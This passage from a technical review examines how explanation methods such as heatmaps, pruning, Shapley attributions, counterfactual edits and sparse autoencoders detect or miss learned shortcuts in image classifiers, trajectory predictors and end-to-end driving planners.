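| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

The first numbers show that heatmaps often highlight a visible tag that the network uses, but the second numbers are nearly as high. For dogs, the plain gradient method matched the tag-only heatmap better on the clean network than on the network with the shortcut. A reader who sees relevance on a tag therefore cannot conclude that the network depends on it. None of the four methods is layer-wise relevance propagation, so these figures do not apply directly to the clustering studies.

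The blurred background was harder to detect than the tag, even for an analyst who knew to look for it. On images without a cue, heatmaps from the two kinds of network differed somewhat, with similarities of 0.32 to 0.42 for three of the methods. An engineer usually has only one planner, so cannot make that comparison. A heatmap of an untagged image also cannot highlight the tag.

Adebayo and colleagues tested two other kinds of explanation. Concept activation measures how much an output depends on a concept that the analyst defines with examples. It raised fewer false alarms than attribution. It also detected the tag and the stripes, but only when the analyst tested for them specifically. Influence functions rank the training images by their effect on an output. For networks with a shortcut, images containing the cue rose in the ranking if the analyst started from an image that contained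 it.

In a separate experiment, 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, rated whether they would recommend a dog classifier for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Without a warning about shortcuts, participants who saw only the classifier's predictions gave the faulty network a median rating of 4. For those who also saw explanations, the median was 3, whichever kind they saw. Even after a warning, the median fell to 2 only among participants who saw concept activation explanations.

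Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations worked for participants without a warning. That is fair if success means rejecting the network, but the explanations did have some effect. Unwarned participants who saw SmoothGrad heatmaps gave the clean network a median rating of 4 and the faulty one a 3, while those who saw only predictions gave both a 4. Medians don't show how many people noticed the shortcut, so they can't be used to estimate detection sensitivity.

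*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more favorable, concluding that some explanations of trained networks may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts. It proposes a way to compare how well different types of explanation do this. A person might still miss the cue when reading explanations from a high-scoring method.

### Approved explanations and hidden shortcuts

Even an attentive reader of faithful explanations can miss a shortcut if the inspected data lack the cue. *Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks* (Linhardt, Müller and Montavon, 2023) describes a hypothetical user who receives a horse classifier from another organization without its training data. The classifier relies on a copyright tag, but the user's own horse photographs have no tags. The user approves the model because every output is correct and every heatmap highlights the horse.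 The model later labels a cat as a horse because the photograph contains the tag.

Their remedy is to weaken whatever the approved examples did not exercise. In a simplified form, the method multiplies the activation $a_i$ of each unit by a factor $c_i$, chosen to minimize

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(c_i a_i - a_i)^2\big] + \lambda c_i^2$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the approved data. The first term keeps the unit's contribution close to what it was on those data, and the second penalizes any response at all. Setting the derivative to zero gives

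$$c_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i^2]}{\mathbb{E}[a_i^2] + \lambda}$$

Suppose the approved frames for the planner contain pedestrians but no crossings. A unit that responds to pedestrians has an average squared activation of 4, and a unit that responds to crossing paint has 0. With $\lambda = 1$, the first keeps 80% of its strength and the second is switched off. A unit that responds to both would be kept, along with its response to paint. Linhardt and colleagues therefore also developed a version that applies the factors to combinations of units, chosen by how the activations vary together in the approved data.

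They tested the method on networks with known shortcuts, using up to 700 clean images per class for the pruning:

- Handwritten digits. A three-pixel mark in the corner had accompanied 70% of the eights in training. Adding the mark to every test image cost the original network about 30% of its accuracy. After pruning, the mark made virtually no difference, and accuracy on clean images stayed within 4% of the original.
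- Skin lesions. Colored patches appeared in 1.5% of the training images of one type of mole. Pruning combinations of units raised accuracy on patched images by more than 10 percentage points, but no method removed the effect completely. Ordinary retraining on clean images left accuracy on patched images almost unchanged.
- Mountain bikes. The shortcut was a gray frame around the picture, and its effect was small. No method improved accuracy on framed images.
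- Film reviews. The researchers added "But that's just my unrefined opinion." to a quarter of the positive reviews in training. When they added the sentence to every test review, accuracy fell from 92.4% to 50%, the level of guessing. The pruned model scored 90.1% on normal reviews and 88.8% with the sentence.

The skin-lesion result matters for a planner because engineers might hope to erase a shortcut with more training on clean drives. Such training gives the network little pressure to unlearn a response that the new data never trigger.

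Linhardt and colleagues simulated the user's approval. In most of the experiments they counted every correctly classified image without the cue as approved, so the results do not measure how carefully real users read explanations. Choosing how strongly to prune is also partly a guess, because a user can measure the accuracy lost on clean data but not the protection gained against a cue missing from the data. The researchers suggest the strongest pruning that lowers validation accuracy by no more than 1% to 5%.

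This rule is risky for driving because the method cannot distinguish a useless cue from a useful one that the approved data happen to lack. When Linhardt and colleagues pruned a network that detects blond hair, it detected fewer of the blond people who wore hats or appeared in blurred pictures, probably because it had lost the weaker cues that helped when hair was hard to see. Pruning a planner with data from ordinary drives could likewise weaken its response to an overturned truck.

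### Shortcuts that test accuracy hides

Ordinary testing can be worse than explanations at detecting shortcuts in the same networks. Delzer and Bender's network for symmetric Camelyon17 scored 99.0% on validation images, which contained the same coincidence as the training images. On test images with equal numbers from each group, it scored 55.3%. Engineers can build a balanced test like this only if they know which cue to balance, and explanations can suggest one.

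Clustering revealed the black bars in Camelyon17 and the background colors in the portraits, which no one had planted, but Delzer and Bender did not test how much the networks depended on them. For the blond-hair network, heatmaps showed that shirt collars counted as evidence against blond hair. Linhardt and colleagues tested this by covering the lower part of the pictures. The network then found more of the blond men and more of the blond people wearing neckties, which supports that reading.

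These finds justify looking at explanations even when sensitivity is low, because one confirmed case is enough to prove that a shortcut exists. False alarms do less damage than misses because engineers can rule them out by editing the image. Engineers can't catch misses this way, because they only run the editing test on cues they already suspect.

### From image classifiers to a planner

The percentages from these experiments should not be used in a safety argument for a planner. Delzer and Bender used one network design, two classes, one intended shortcut at a time and small datasets. A planner produces continuous outputs from a moving scene, and it may combine several shortcuts. A driving dataset may also contain more examples of a rare situation. One percent of 200,000 frames is 2,000, although those frames may come from only a few encounters.

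A shortcut can stay hidden in any type of network if the inspected data lack the cue, so that result does carry over to driving. The type of cue probably matters in driving as well. Crossing paint is visible and easy to name, like the hospital tag. Haze or low sun changes the whole picture, as blur does, and may be much harder to recognize in a heatmap.

Engineers can estimate detection sensitivity by planting shortcuts in copies of their own planner. For instance, they could add a faint smudge to the training frames in which the car brakes, then edit frames to check that the smudge makes the trained copies brake. Readers who do not know about the smudge would then examine explanations from these faulty copies and from clean ones. The share of faulty copies they flag estimates sensitivity for cues like the smudge, and the share of clean copies they flag is the false-alarm rate.

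Both rates determine how much engineers can learn from a search that finds no shortcut. Suppose 10 of 100 planners have a shortcut, and the readers flag 80% of faulty planners and 30% of clean ones. They flag 8 faulty and 27 clean planners. Of the 65 that pass, 2 are faulty, so passing lowers the probability of a shortcut from 10% to about 3%. If the readers flagged only 30% of faulty planners, the same rate as for clean ones, 7 of the 70 that passed would be faulty, and the probability would still be 10%. Sensitivity also affects how many drives engineers need to examine before claiming that a shortcut is absent. Sensitivity measured on bold, planted cues will probably be too high for the faint ones that a planner picks up by itself.

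## Attributions aggregated over driving datasets

Engineers can plant shortcuts to measure how well a search works, but they also need to know what a driving model has learned by itself. Several research groups have explained driving components on many recorded scenes and combined the results into a claim about the whole component. Some studied trajectory predictors, which forecast where other road users will go, and others studied image classifiers, which identify a property of the scene, such as whether it contains a car. Researchers need to combine the explanations carefully because some averages hide the effects that an engineer is looking for.

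### Dividing a prediction error among road users

A trajectory predictor takes in the recent paths of a target road user and its neighbors, and outputs several possible future paths for the target, often with probabilities. Suppose the target is a pedestrian at the curb, with a cyclist approaching and a van parked nearby. To find out whether the cyclist helps the prediction, engineers can delete the cyclist from the input and see how the error changes. The answer may depend on whether the van is in the input, since the predictor can combine information from both.

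Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, deal with this by averaging over all possible sets of other neighbors. Let $N$ be the set of $n$ neighbors, and let $v(S)$ be the model's performance when it receives only the neighbors in the subset $S$. The contribution of neighbor $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big)$$

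The difference on the right is what the model gains when $i$ joins the neighbors in $S$. The fraction is the probability that exactly those neighbors come before $i$ in a random order.

In the example, performance is the negative of the error, so a positive contribution means a better prediction. With neither neighbor in the input, the predicted path is off by 2.0 meters on average. The error is 1.2 meters with only the cyclist, 2.5 with only the van and 1.9 with both. The cyclist lowers the error by 0.8 meters when added first and by 0.6 when added after the van, so its Shapley value is the average, +0.7. The van raises the error by 0.5 meters when added first and by 0.7 when added after the cyclist, so its value is −0.6. The two values sum to 0.1 because Shapley values always sum to the total change in performance, which here is the drop in error from 2.0 meters with neither neighbor to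 1.9 with both.

The exact calculation needs a model run for every subset, and 20 neighbors have 1,048,576 subsets. Analysts therefore estimate the values by sampling. They shuffle the neighbors, add them to the scene one at a time and record how much each addition changes the error. Averaging over 100 shuffles of 20 neighbors takes about 2,000 runs, and more shuffles make the estimate more precise.

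These values differ from the heatmaps in earlier sections because they explain the model's error instead of its output. Engineers can compute them only for recorded scenes, where they know which way the pedestrian went. A value of zero also doesn't prove that a neighbor had no effect on the prediction. If the cyclist's presence shifts the predicted path from one meter left of the true path to one meter right, the prediction changes by two meters but the error stays the same.

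### How averaging can cancel opposite effects

Each neighbor has a large effect on the error, but the effects are in opposite directions and nearly cancel. The error is 1.9 meters with both neighbors and 2.0 with neither, so an engineer who compared only those two figures would wrongly conclude that neighbors hardly matter.

The same thing can happen across scenes. In a second scene, a pedestrian steps out from behind the van, and knowing about the van improves the prediction by 0.8 meters. The cyclist is riding away and misleads the model by 0.5. The summary of the two scenes depends on the aggregation rule:

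| Rule | Result in meters |
|---|---|
| Average contribution of the cyclist | +0.10 |
| Average contribution of the van | +0.10 |
| Average of the largest contribution in each scene | +0.75 |
| Average size of a contribution, ignoring its sign | 0.65 |

The plain averages make both neighbors look almost irrelevant. Taking the largest contribution in each scene prevents this but hides harmful effects. If the van contributes −0.9 in some scene and the cyclist 0, the largest contribution is 0, the same as if the model had ignored them both. The average absolute contribution includes harmful effects but mixes them with helpful ones.

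None of these rules reveals rare effects well. Suppose a neighbor improves the prediction by 2 meters in one scene out of 200 and has no effect in the others. Its average contribution is only 0.01 meters, but that scene may be the one in which a child follows another into the road. Engineers who aggregate attributions should therefore also report the distribution of values, including the share of scenes with a large effect and the most extreme cases.

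### Predictors that gain nothing from neighbors

*You Mostly Walk Alone* (Makansi, von Kügelgen et al., 2021) was the first paper to apply feature attribution to trajectory prediction. The developers of the models it studied had partly credited the models' good results to how they handle interactions between road users. Makansi and colleagues asked whether the models use information about neighboring road users at all.

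Most of these predictors represent a scene as a graph in which links carry information from each neighbor to the target. To drop a neighbor, the researchers cut its link. They treated the target's own past path as another feature and compared it with a target that stands still. They then averaged the contribution of the past path over all scenes. A plain average makes less sense for neighbors, because each scene has different ones and most of them don't affect the target. The researchers therefore took the most helpful neighbor in each scene and averaged its contribution over the scenes:

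$$\phi_{\text{social}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\max_j \phi_j\big]$$

They call the result the social interaction score. As a check, they added a random road user from another scene or time, who could not have influenced the target. If a model has learned how road users interact, the real neighbors should improve its predictions more than the random road user does.

The researchers tested predictors on two collections of pedestrian and campus traffic and on nuScenes, a driving dataset from Boston and Singapore. In all three, the target's past path contributed by far the most. The social interaction score was close to zero, and the random road user scored almost the same as the real neighbors. The result differed on SportVU, a dataset of the movements of basketball players, who constantly react to each other.

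Removing all the neighbors leads to the same conclusion. The table gives the average distance between the true path and the closest of the predicted ones. The datasets use different units, so the errors are comparable only within a dataset. Trajectron++Edge is a variant that Makansi and colleagues built, with a separate link for each neighbor:

| Predictor | Dataset | Error with neighbors | Error without neighbors |
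|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | nuScenes | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Trajectron++Edge | nuScenes | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| PECNet | Stanford Drone (campus) | 9.29 | 9.28 |
| Trajectron++ | SportVU | 4.86 | 6.62 |
| Trajectron++Edge | SportVU | 4.78 | 7.49 |
| PECNet | SportVU | 7.95 | 9.78 |

The predictors gained almost nothing from neighbors on the standard benchmarks. Makansi and colleagues go further in their summary, calling the predictors "unable to reason about interactions" on those benchmarks, but the basketball results show that the same designs can learn to use neighbors when doing so improves their predictions.

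The social interaction score does not measure harm from neighbors, and the comparison with and without neighbors could miss helpful and harmful effects that cancel out. But each measurement partly makes up for the other's limitation. If even the most helpful neighbor usually contributes little, there is little help for harmful neighbors to cancel, and widespread harm would have made the error drop when the researchers removed all neighbors. Neighbors could still have large effects in a few scenes, and the researchers point out that interactions are rare and brief but can be crucial.

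The choice of error measure matters too. For Social-STGCNN, which predicts pedestrians' paths, removing the neighbors left the distance to the closest predicted path unchanged at 0.45, but worsened a second score from −1.05 to −0.95 (lower is better). That score penalizes a model for giving the true path a low probability.

Removing a road user can also produce a scene unlike any in the training data, and that unfamiliarity could cause part of the change in error. Makansi and colleagues tested this on the basketball data by replacing neighboring players with random ones from other games instead of deleting them, and their conclusions stayed the same.

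The study's results are better evidence about the models than about traffic. A low score does not show that pedestrians ignore each other, since a model may have failed to learn how they respond to each other. The nuScenes dataset also covers little driving, with just over 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each, or less than six hours in total, and the researchers tested the models on only part of it.

### Helpful and harmful neighbors

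Five years later, *Super Agents and Confounders* (Jost, Paparusso et al., 2026) reported different results for newer predictors. It computed Shapley values for individual neighbors in five models. QEANet and LAformer used nuScenes, while MTR, EDA and BeTop used the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a larger collection of recorded traffic. The paper calls neighbors that improve a prediction "super agents" and those that worsen it "confounding agents".

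The attributions were checked with an insertion test, which starts from a scene with only the target, adds neighbors in order from the most helpful to the most harmful, and measures the error after each step. For QEANet on nuScenes, the error fell as the first few neighbors were added, then rose as the rest were added. The rise was steeper on validation scenes than on training scenes, which suggests that the model had memorized irrelevant details about neighbors during training.

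The next table compares the error with all neighbors, with only the helpful ones and with none. The last column, calculated from the others, shows how much of the benefit from helpful neighbors remains when the harmful ones are also present. All errors are in meters, but the two datasets measure them differently, so they are not comparable between datasets:

| Predictor | Dataset | All neighbors | Only helpful | None | Benefit kept |
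|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QEANet | nuScenes | 1.053 | 0.961 | 1.116 | 41% |
| LAformer | nuScenes | 0.948 | 0.882 | 1.024 | 54% |
| MTR | Waymo | 0.700 | 0.695 | 0.893 | 97% |
| EDA | Waymo | 0.673 | 0.667 | 0.841 | 97% |
| BeTop | Waymo, interactive scenes | 0.988 | 0.912 | 1.221 | 75% |

Jost and colleagues write that the positive and negative contributions nearly cancel out, leaving only a marginal gain over ignoring neighbors. This is roughly true for QEANet, which loses more than half of the possible benefit, but not for MTR and EDA, which keep almost all of it. Removing all the neighbors raises MTR's error by 28%, while removing only the harmful ones lowers it by less than 1%. The difference between the datasets may come from the scenes, the amount of training data or the models, but the experiments do not separate these causes.

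A predictor on the road could not reach the error measured with only helpful neighbors, because identifying those neighbors requires knowing the target's true path. Choosing neighbors after seeing the outcome also makes a prediction look better than it should. If neighbors pushed the forecast in random directions, some would happen to push it toward the true path in any one scene, and keeping only those would lower the error even though the model had learned nothing about interactions. The gap between "all" and "only helpful" therefore overstates how much a better filter could gain.

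Jost and colleagues tested whether a neighbor's influence is stable by training QEANet five times from different random starting points and recording which neighbors helped each time. The results from the five networks differed about as much as they would by chance, which would make all five match for only one neighbor in 16. When the researchers ran a single trained network five times with different random draws in the prediction step, the results were much more consistent, and most neighbors either helped every time or harmed every time.

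A retrained predictor therefore needs its own attributions, even if its design, training data and overall error are unchanged.

The researchers also compared MTR's attributions with human labels of which road users influence the recorded vehicle. Road users labeled as influential were only slightly more likely than chance to improve the prediction. But removing them changed MTR's error by 61.7% on average, compared with 12.7% for removing the others. For EDA, the figures were 72.7% and 17.0%. So both models respond more to the road users that matter, though the response doesn't always improve the prediction. An engineer needs both comparisons because the first measures only the direction of an effect and the second only its size.

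To address this, Jost and colleagues added a component that limits how much information about the neighbors reaches the rest of the model. It lowered MTR's change in error after removals to 58.1% and 11.6%. Which neighbors helped still varied between networks from different training runs, and they acknowledge that the component doesn't solve the underlying problem.

These results also leave out some of the hardest traffic. To save computing time, the comparison of neighbors for MTR and EDA included only scenes with at most 24 road users. A busy city intersection can easily have more.

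### Image patches that look like a car to the network

A perception network may detect a car partly because of what usually surrounds cars. In *Patch Shortcuts*, Rosenzweig, Sicking and colleagues looked for such cues in A2D2, a dataset of 41,277 street images, and tested them on a network they treated as a black box.

The researchers deliberately chose a simple task, deciding whether an image contains a car. They classed images with at least 2% car pixels as "car" and those with at most 0.3% as "no car", and discarded the rest. A2D2 labels every pixel by object type. The networks were not given these pixel labels in training, so the researchers could use them to check whether a suspicious part of an image showed a car.

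Rosenzweig and colleagues tested a ResNet-50, a common image classifier, which reached 97.5% accuracy. To find candidate shortcuts, they trained a second network, a BagNet, on the same task. A BagNet scores each small patch of the image separately and averages the scores, so its heatmap is an exact breakdown of its output. They selected patches that contained no car but whose "car" score was in the top 1% across the whole dataset. Many of these patches showed trees, buildings, trash cans or curbs at the sides of the road.

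To find out whether the ResNet-50 responded to the same patches, they copied each one and pasted it into the image it came from, at each of 198 positions in turn. An insertion succeeded if it made the network report a car where there was none. They repeated this with random car-free patches, and with shortcut patches whose content they had destroyed by shuffling the pixels or replacing them with their average color:

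| Patch inserted | Successful positions out of 198, on average |
|---|---|
| Shortcut patch | 20.6 |
| Random car-free patch | 11.9 |
| Shortcut patch with content destroyed | 5 to 8 |

The shortcut patches fooled the ResNet-50 more often than the others, so some of what the BagNet had learned also applied to the ResNet-50. The effect was modest, because random patches succeeded more than half as often. Even patches without meaningful content sometimes worked, probably because pasting creates artificial edges. On the BagNet itself, shortcut patches succeeded at 67.4 positions on average and random ones at 10.7, so much of the shortcut patches' advantage did not transfer to the ResNet-50.

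The ResNet-50 was most sensitive to patches in the lower part of the image, where the road is, and especially on the left, where oncoming cars appear. Patches pasted above street level had almost no effect. An average over all positions therefore understates how easily a patch in the oncoming lane can fool the network.

The test shows that certain patches can produce a false car in an altered image, but not that the network's output on the original image depended on the trash can or the curb. Showing that would require testing edits to the original image. The search also relies on a BagNet, which can only find cues that fit inside a small patch. It cannot find a shortcut based on haze or on the layout of the whole street, or one that only the ResNet-50 has learned.

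Other researchers have studied context by altering whole objects. Rosenzweig and colleagues mention an experiment by Shetty and colleagues, who cut cars out of images to see how well a network could still outline the sidewalk. Rosenfeld and colleagues moved objects within an image, which affected a detector's results for objects far from the ones they moved. Attribution can help engineers decide what to alter, for example by showing how much of a network's evidence for "car" lies on the road. Engineers should average positive and negative relevance separately over a dataset so that opposite effects don't cancel.

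### From edited images to a hypothesis in words

A heatmap or a cluster still leaves a person to work out what the cue is. Zablocki, Gerard and colleagues (2024), in *GIFT*, automated this step and then tested the result. Their method starts from counterfactual images, which are recorded images with small, realistic changes that reverse a classifier's output. It has four main stages:

1. Generate counterfactuals for many images.
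2. Have a model that handles both images and text describe what changed in each pair.
3. Give all the descriptions to a language model, which looks for recurring changes and proposes candidate explanations of the classifier as a whole.
4. Test the candidates. The method first discards cues that have little statistical connection with the classifier's output. It then adds or removes each remaining cue in other images and counts how often the output changes.

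For driving, the researchers used BDD-OIA, a set of front-camera images of city traffic labeled with the actions open to the driver. They explained a classifier that predicts whether the car can turn right. Zemni and colleagues had built this classifier for an earlier study and planted a shortcut in it by training it to output "cannot turn right" whenever there were vehicles on the left.

The method proposed "dense traffic in left lane" as one of its explanations. To score it, the researchers counted two kinds of change. Let $p_+$ be the share of images in which the output follows the cue, so that adding traffic to the left lane changes the answer to "cannot turn right" or removing it changes the answer to "can turn right". Let $p_-$ be the share in which the opposite happens. The causal concept effect is the difference:

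$$\text{CaCE} = p_+ - p_-$$

For left-lane traffic, $p_+$ was 47% and the causal concept effect was 45%, so the output moved the opposite way in about 2% of the images. Reporting both numbers lets readers detect a cue whose opposing effects cancel out. If a cue pushed the output one way in 30% of the images and the other way in another 30%, its causal concept effect would be zero, but $p_+$ would still be 30%.

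Two other explanations passed the test. "Dense traffic" had an effect of 51%, and "dense traffic close to ego-vehicle" (the car with the camera) had an effect of 27%. Zablocki and colleagues consider both reasonable because heavy traffic can block a turn. But the three cues overlap. An edit that fills the whole street with cars also puts cars in the left lane, so some of the 51% may come from the planted shortcut. Running the same edits on a classifier without the shortcut would show how much.

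The researchers compared their method with several alternatives:

| Approach | Did it reveal the left-lane shortcut? |
|---|---|
| People propose explanations from images and outputs | No |
| A language model proposes explanations without counterfactuals | No |
| People look at counterfactual images | 65% of participants found it |
| The full method, but with separate descriptions of the two images in a pair | No |
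| The full method | Yes |

The figures for people come from Zemni and colleagues. The 65% is a rare direct measurement of human readers' detection sensitivity on a driving task, but it applies only to this shortcut and this kind of explanation. None of the alternatives used clustered heatmaps, so the comparison doesn't show whether clustering would have found the shortcut.

A single pair of images is rarely enough to suggest a useful explanation, because a counterfactual usually changes several things at once. In one example, a bus appeared in the left lane, but the street lighting and the vehicles elsewhere also changed. Zablocki and colleagues report in the first version of their paper that it took about 20 pairs for the language model to propose useful explanations for the driving images, compared with three for simple synthetic scenes. Any cue left off the list of candidates at this stage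 is not checked in the later editing test.

Other experiments in the paper show why the editing test is necessary. For a classifier that labels faces as old or young, a receding hairline was the cue with the strongest statistical connection to the output, but adding or removing it changed the output as expected in only 5% of the images. Glasses had a weaker connection but a larger effect, at 16%. Changing both together raised the figure to 25.4%, more than the sum of the two. A planner might similarly not respond to crossing paint or a traffic light alone but slow down when both are present, and testing one cue at a time would miss this.

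The researchers also tested the method on 12 classifiers trained on synthetic images of simple objects, each with a known rule such as "a purple object is present". The method ranked the true rule first for 11 of them. For the other classifier, the language model proposed "red object" and "metal object" separately, and a person had to combine them into the true rule, "red metal object".

### Clusters of recorded failures

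For engineers, why a model failed is often a more urgent question than which cues it uses. HUDD (heatmap-based unsupervised debugging of deep neural networks) resembles spectral relevance analysis, but it clusters only the heatmaps of images on which a network failed. If the images in a cluster share a feature, such as an unusual head position in a driver-monitoring camera, that feature may be the cause of the failures.

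That choice limits what the clusters can show. Suppose the planner fails to slow down in 60 of 2,000 recorded frames with a pedestrian in the road, and clustering shows that 30 of the failures happened in rain. If half of all the frames were in rain, the failure rate is 3% in both rain and dry weather, so rain makes no difference. If only 100 frames were in rain, the failure rate is 30% in rain and less than 2% in dry weather. The clusters are the same in both cases, so engineers need the frames without a failure to tell the cases apart.

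Clever Hans behavior also escapes this kind of analysis when it produces the right answer, because those frames are not among the failures.

The main limitation of clustering observed failures is that it can't reveal failures no one has seen yet. If the test drives never included low sun on wet asphalt, no cluster will contain a failure that occurs only in those conditions. Better heatmaps, other image features or a better clustering algorithm would still describe only the same 60 frames. Engineers can use the clusters to decide which similar frames to collect or which conditions to test next, but even a complete explanation of past failures isn't evidence that no other kind exists.

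### From a benchmark to a stated domain

Taken as claims about a model, the findings are of different kinds and apply to different sets of scenes:

| Study | Existence claim | Frequency or average | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makansi and colleagues | Some predictors use neighbors in basketball | Neighbors bring almost no average benefit in the traffic data | Test scenes of each benchmark |
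| Jost and colleagues | Some neighbors make a prediction worse | QEANet keeps 41% of the benefit from helpful neighbors | nuScenes scenes, for networks trained by the researchers |
| Rosenzweig and colleagues | Some car-free patches make a network report a car | Shortcut patches succeed at about 10% of positions | Altered A2D2 images in a simplified task |
| Zablocki and colleagues | A classifier relies on left-lane traffic | Editing this cue changes the output as expected in 47% of images | Edited BDD-OIA images, for a planted shortcut |

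The existence claims are the most secure, because the researchers changed the input and saw the output or the error change, but they apply only to the networks tested. The frequencies depend on the scenes in each benchmark, and none of the four studies defines an ODD or weights its results by exposure (how often each condition occurs in real operation).

Weighting could change the direction of a result as well as its size, so an average from a benchmark may be misleading for the vehicle's domain. Suppose that information about neighbors reduces a predictor's error by 0.3 meters in dense traffic and increases it by 0.1 meters in light traffic. On a benchmark with equal numbers of dense and light scenes, the information reduces error by 0.1 meters on average. If the vehicle will spend only 10% of its time in dense traffic, the average reduction is 0.1 × 0.3 − 0.9 × 0.1 = −0.06 meters, which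 means the information increases error overall.

Reweighting requires separate attributions for each condition, so it cannot correct for conditions the researchers left out, such as scenes with more than 24 road users.

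## Cataloging a driving model's internal features over recorded drives

Each heatmap explains one frame, so an engineer comparing two frames has to judge whether the highlighted pixels mean the same thing in both. Researchers can instead record the network's internal activations on many frames, learn one dictionary of recurring features from all of them, and describe each frame by its active features. For the example planner, a frame's description might be "pedestrian ahead, crossing paint, low speed".

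Clustering heatmaps puts each frame in one group, whereas a feature dictionary can assign several features to the same frame. Engineers can count the frames in which a feature is active and switch the feature off to see what the planner does without it.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A layer's activation $x$ is a list of numbers, and a single number in it rarely has a clear meaning. Networks seem to represent more features than a layer has numbers, so the features share the space as overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition.

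A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that tries to separate the directions. In slightly simplified form, the version that Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, use for robot arms works as follows:

1. The encoder multiplies the activation by a matrix of weights, adds a bias and sets negative results to zero: $z = \text{ReLU}(Wx + b)$.
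2. The result $z$ is the code. It has one number for each feature in the dictionary, and most of them are zero. The others show which features are active and how strongly.
3. The decoder rebuilds the activation by adding up the features' directions $u_i$, each multiplied by its number in the code: $\hat{x} = c + \sum_i z_i u_i$, where $c$ is another bias.
4. Training adjusts the encoder and the directions to make the loss small, while the original network stays unchanged:

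$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

The first term penalizes a poor reconstruction and the second penalizes using many features. Another way to keep the code sparse is to retain only its $k$ largest numbers.

Suppose the planner's activation has two numbers and the dictionary has three directions: (1, 0) for a pedestrian, (−0.6, 0.8) for crossing paint and (−0.6, −0.8) for a red light. The biases are zero, and the encoder uses the same directions as its weights. If only the pedestrian feature is present in a frame, with strength 2, the activation is (2, 0). The encoder computes 2, −1.2 and −1.2, so the code is (2, 0, 0) and the decoder rebuilds the activation exactly.

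In a frame with the same pedestrian plus paint of strength 1, the activation is (1.4, 0.8). The encoder computes 1.4, −0.2 and −1.48, so the code is (1.4, 0, 0). The catalog entry omits the paint, even though the dictionary has a direction for it. The correct code, (2, 1, 0), would have a lower loss (0.3 instead of 0.78 with $\lambda = 0.1$), so training will push the encoder toward producing it.

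Weights of (1, 0.75) for the pedestrian and (0, 1.25) for the paint give the correct strengths in both frames. But if a red light of strength 1 replaces the paint, they give the pedestrian a strength of 0.8 instead of 2. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) suggests this is a general weakness, because the usual encoders are nearly linear and probably too simple to find the best sparse code.

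### Features that feed a trajectory score

*Driving the Wrong Way* (Motzkus and Bernhard, 2026) applied the method to two end-to-end driving models, GTRS and iPad, using the NAVSIM benchmark of recorded drives. Both models predict a quality score for each of many candidate trajectories and choose the highest-scoring one. GTRS has a separate output, or head, for each part of the score, such as avoiding collisions, making progress and obeying traffic lights.

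The researchers placed the sparse autoencoder directly before the scoring step, where the model has one activation for each candidate trajectory. The same frame can therefore have different active features for driving straight and for turning left.

They trained 12 dictionaries for GTRS and measured how well the model drove when its heads received the reconstruction instead of the original activation. The table shows six of them. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction preserves, and a higher driving score is better:

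| Type of dictionary | Features | Active at once | Never active | Explained variance | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 64 | 16 | 7.8% | 96.5% | 0.485 |
| TopK | 128 | 32 | 8.6% | 98.1% | 0.418 |
| TopK | 256 | 64 | 0% | 99.5% | 0.497 |
| TopK | 1,024 | 128 | 4.5% | 99.2% | 0.552 |
| Matryoshka (nested dictionaries) | 1,024 | 128 | 16% | 99.6% | 0.524 |
| Archetypal (directions built from data points) | 1,024 | 128 | 16.3% | 87.3% | 0.151 |
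| Original model, no dictionary | – | – | – | – | 0.524 |

Explained variance is a poor guide to how much the reconstruction affects driving. The 128-feature dictionary explained more variance than the 64-feature one, but the model drove worse with it. Motzkus and Bernhard favored a medium size. Single features tracked the car's speed, acceleration and driving command most closely in the 256-feature dictionary, and the two researchers worried that a larger one would memorize individual situations, because NAVSIM contains several frames of each.

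To name the features, they looked at the frames that activated each one most strongly, grouped features that were active together, and traced features back to camera pixels with a form of relevance propagation. They found groups for intersections and lane markings, for following other vehicles, and for straight roads. Several features responded to a car ahead but differed in their sensitivity to its distance, type and color.

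They also removed inputs to see which features changed. Removing iPad's rear camera changed no features, and they found no measurable gradient from the prediction back to that camera. The model had apparently learned to ignore it, which an engineer would want to know before relying on iPad to detect a vehicle approaching from behind.

An active feature does not necessarily support the chosen trajectory. In one scene, a feature for yellow road markings at left turns was strongly active but counted against the trajectory GTRS chose, which went straight on. Counting how often a feature is active therefore does not measure how often it supports the chosen trajectory.

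To measure a feature's influence on a head, Motzkus and Bernhard replaced its value with its average $\bar{z}_i$ over the dataset. If $f_h(z)$ is the output of head $h$, the influence of feature $i$ is

$$I_{h,i} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,|f_h(z) - f_h(z^{(i \leftarrow \bar{z}_i)})|\,\big]$$

This measure uses an absolute value, so it does not show the direction of an effect. The features for a car ahead influenced every head, including the one for obeying traffic lights. The researchers explain this as a learned correlation, since a car close in front often means there is an intersection or a traffic light.

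That would be a shortcut, and the intervention shows that the traffic-light head responds to the feature. However, the researchers computed these links from only the ten frames that activated each feature most strongly. They also kept links that were strong relative to the same head's strongest link, so a head that barely responds to anything can still appear to have a strong one. Editing the lead car out of the image while leaving the traffic light in place would be a more direct test.

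### Removing three features

Motzkus and Bernhard then set three GTRS features to zero in every scene. They chose feature 177 because it had a negative influence on several heads, and features 59 and 71 because they correlated closely with it and also influenced several heads:

| Measure | Dictionary inserted | Three features removed |
|---|---|---|
| Overall driving score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |
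| No at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Staying in the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Correct driving direction | 0.894 | 0.965 |
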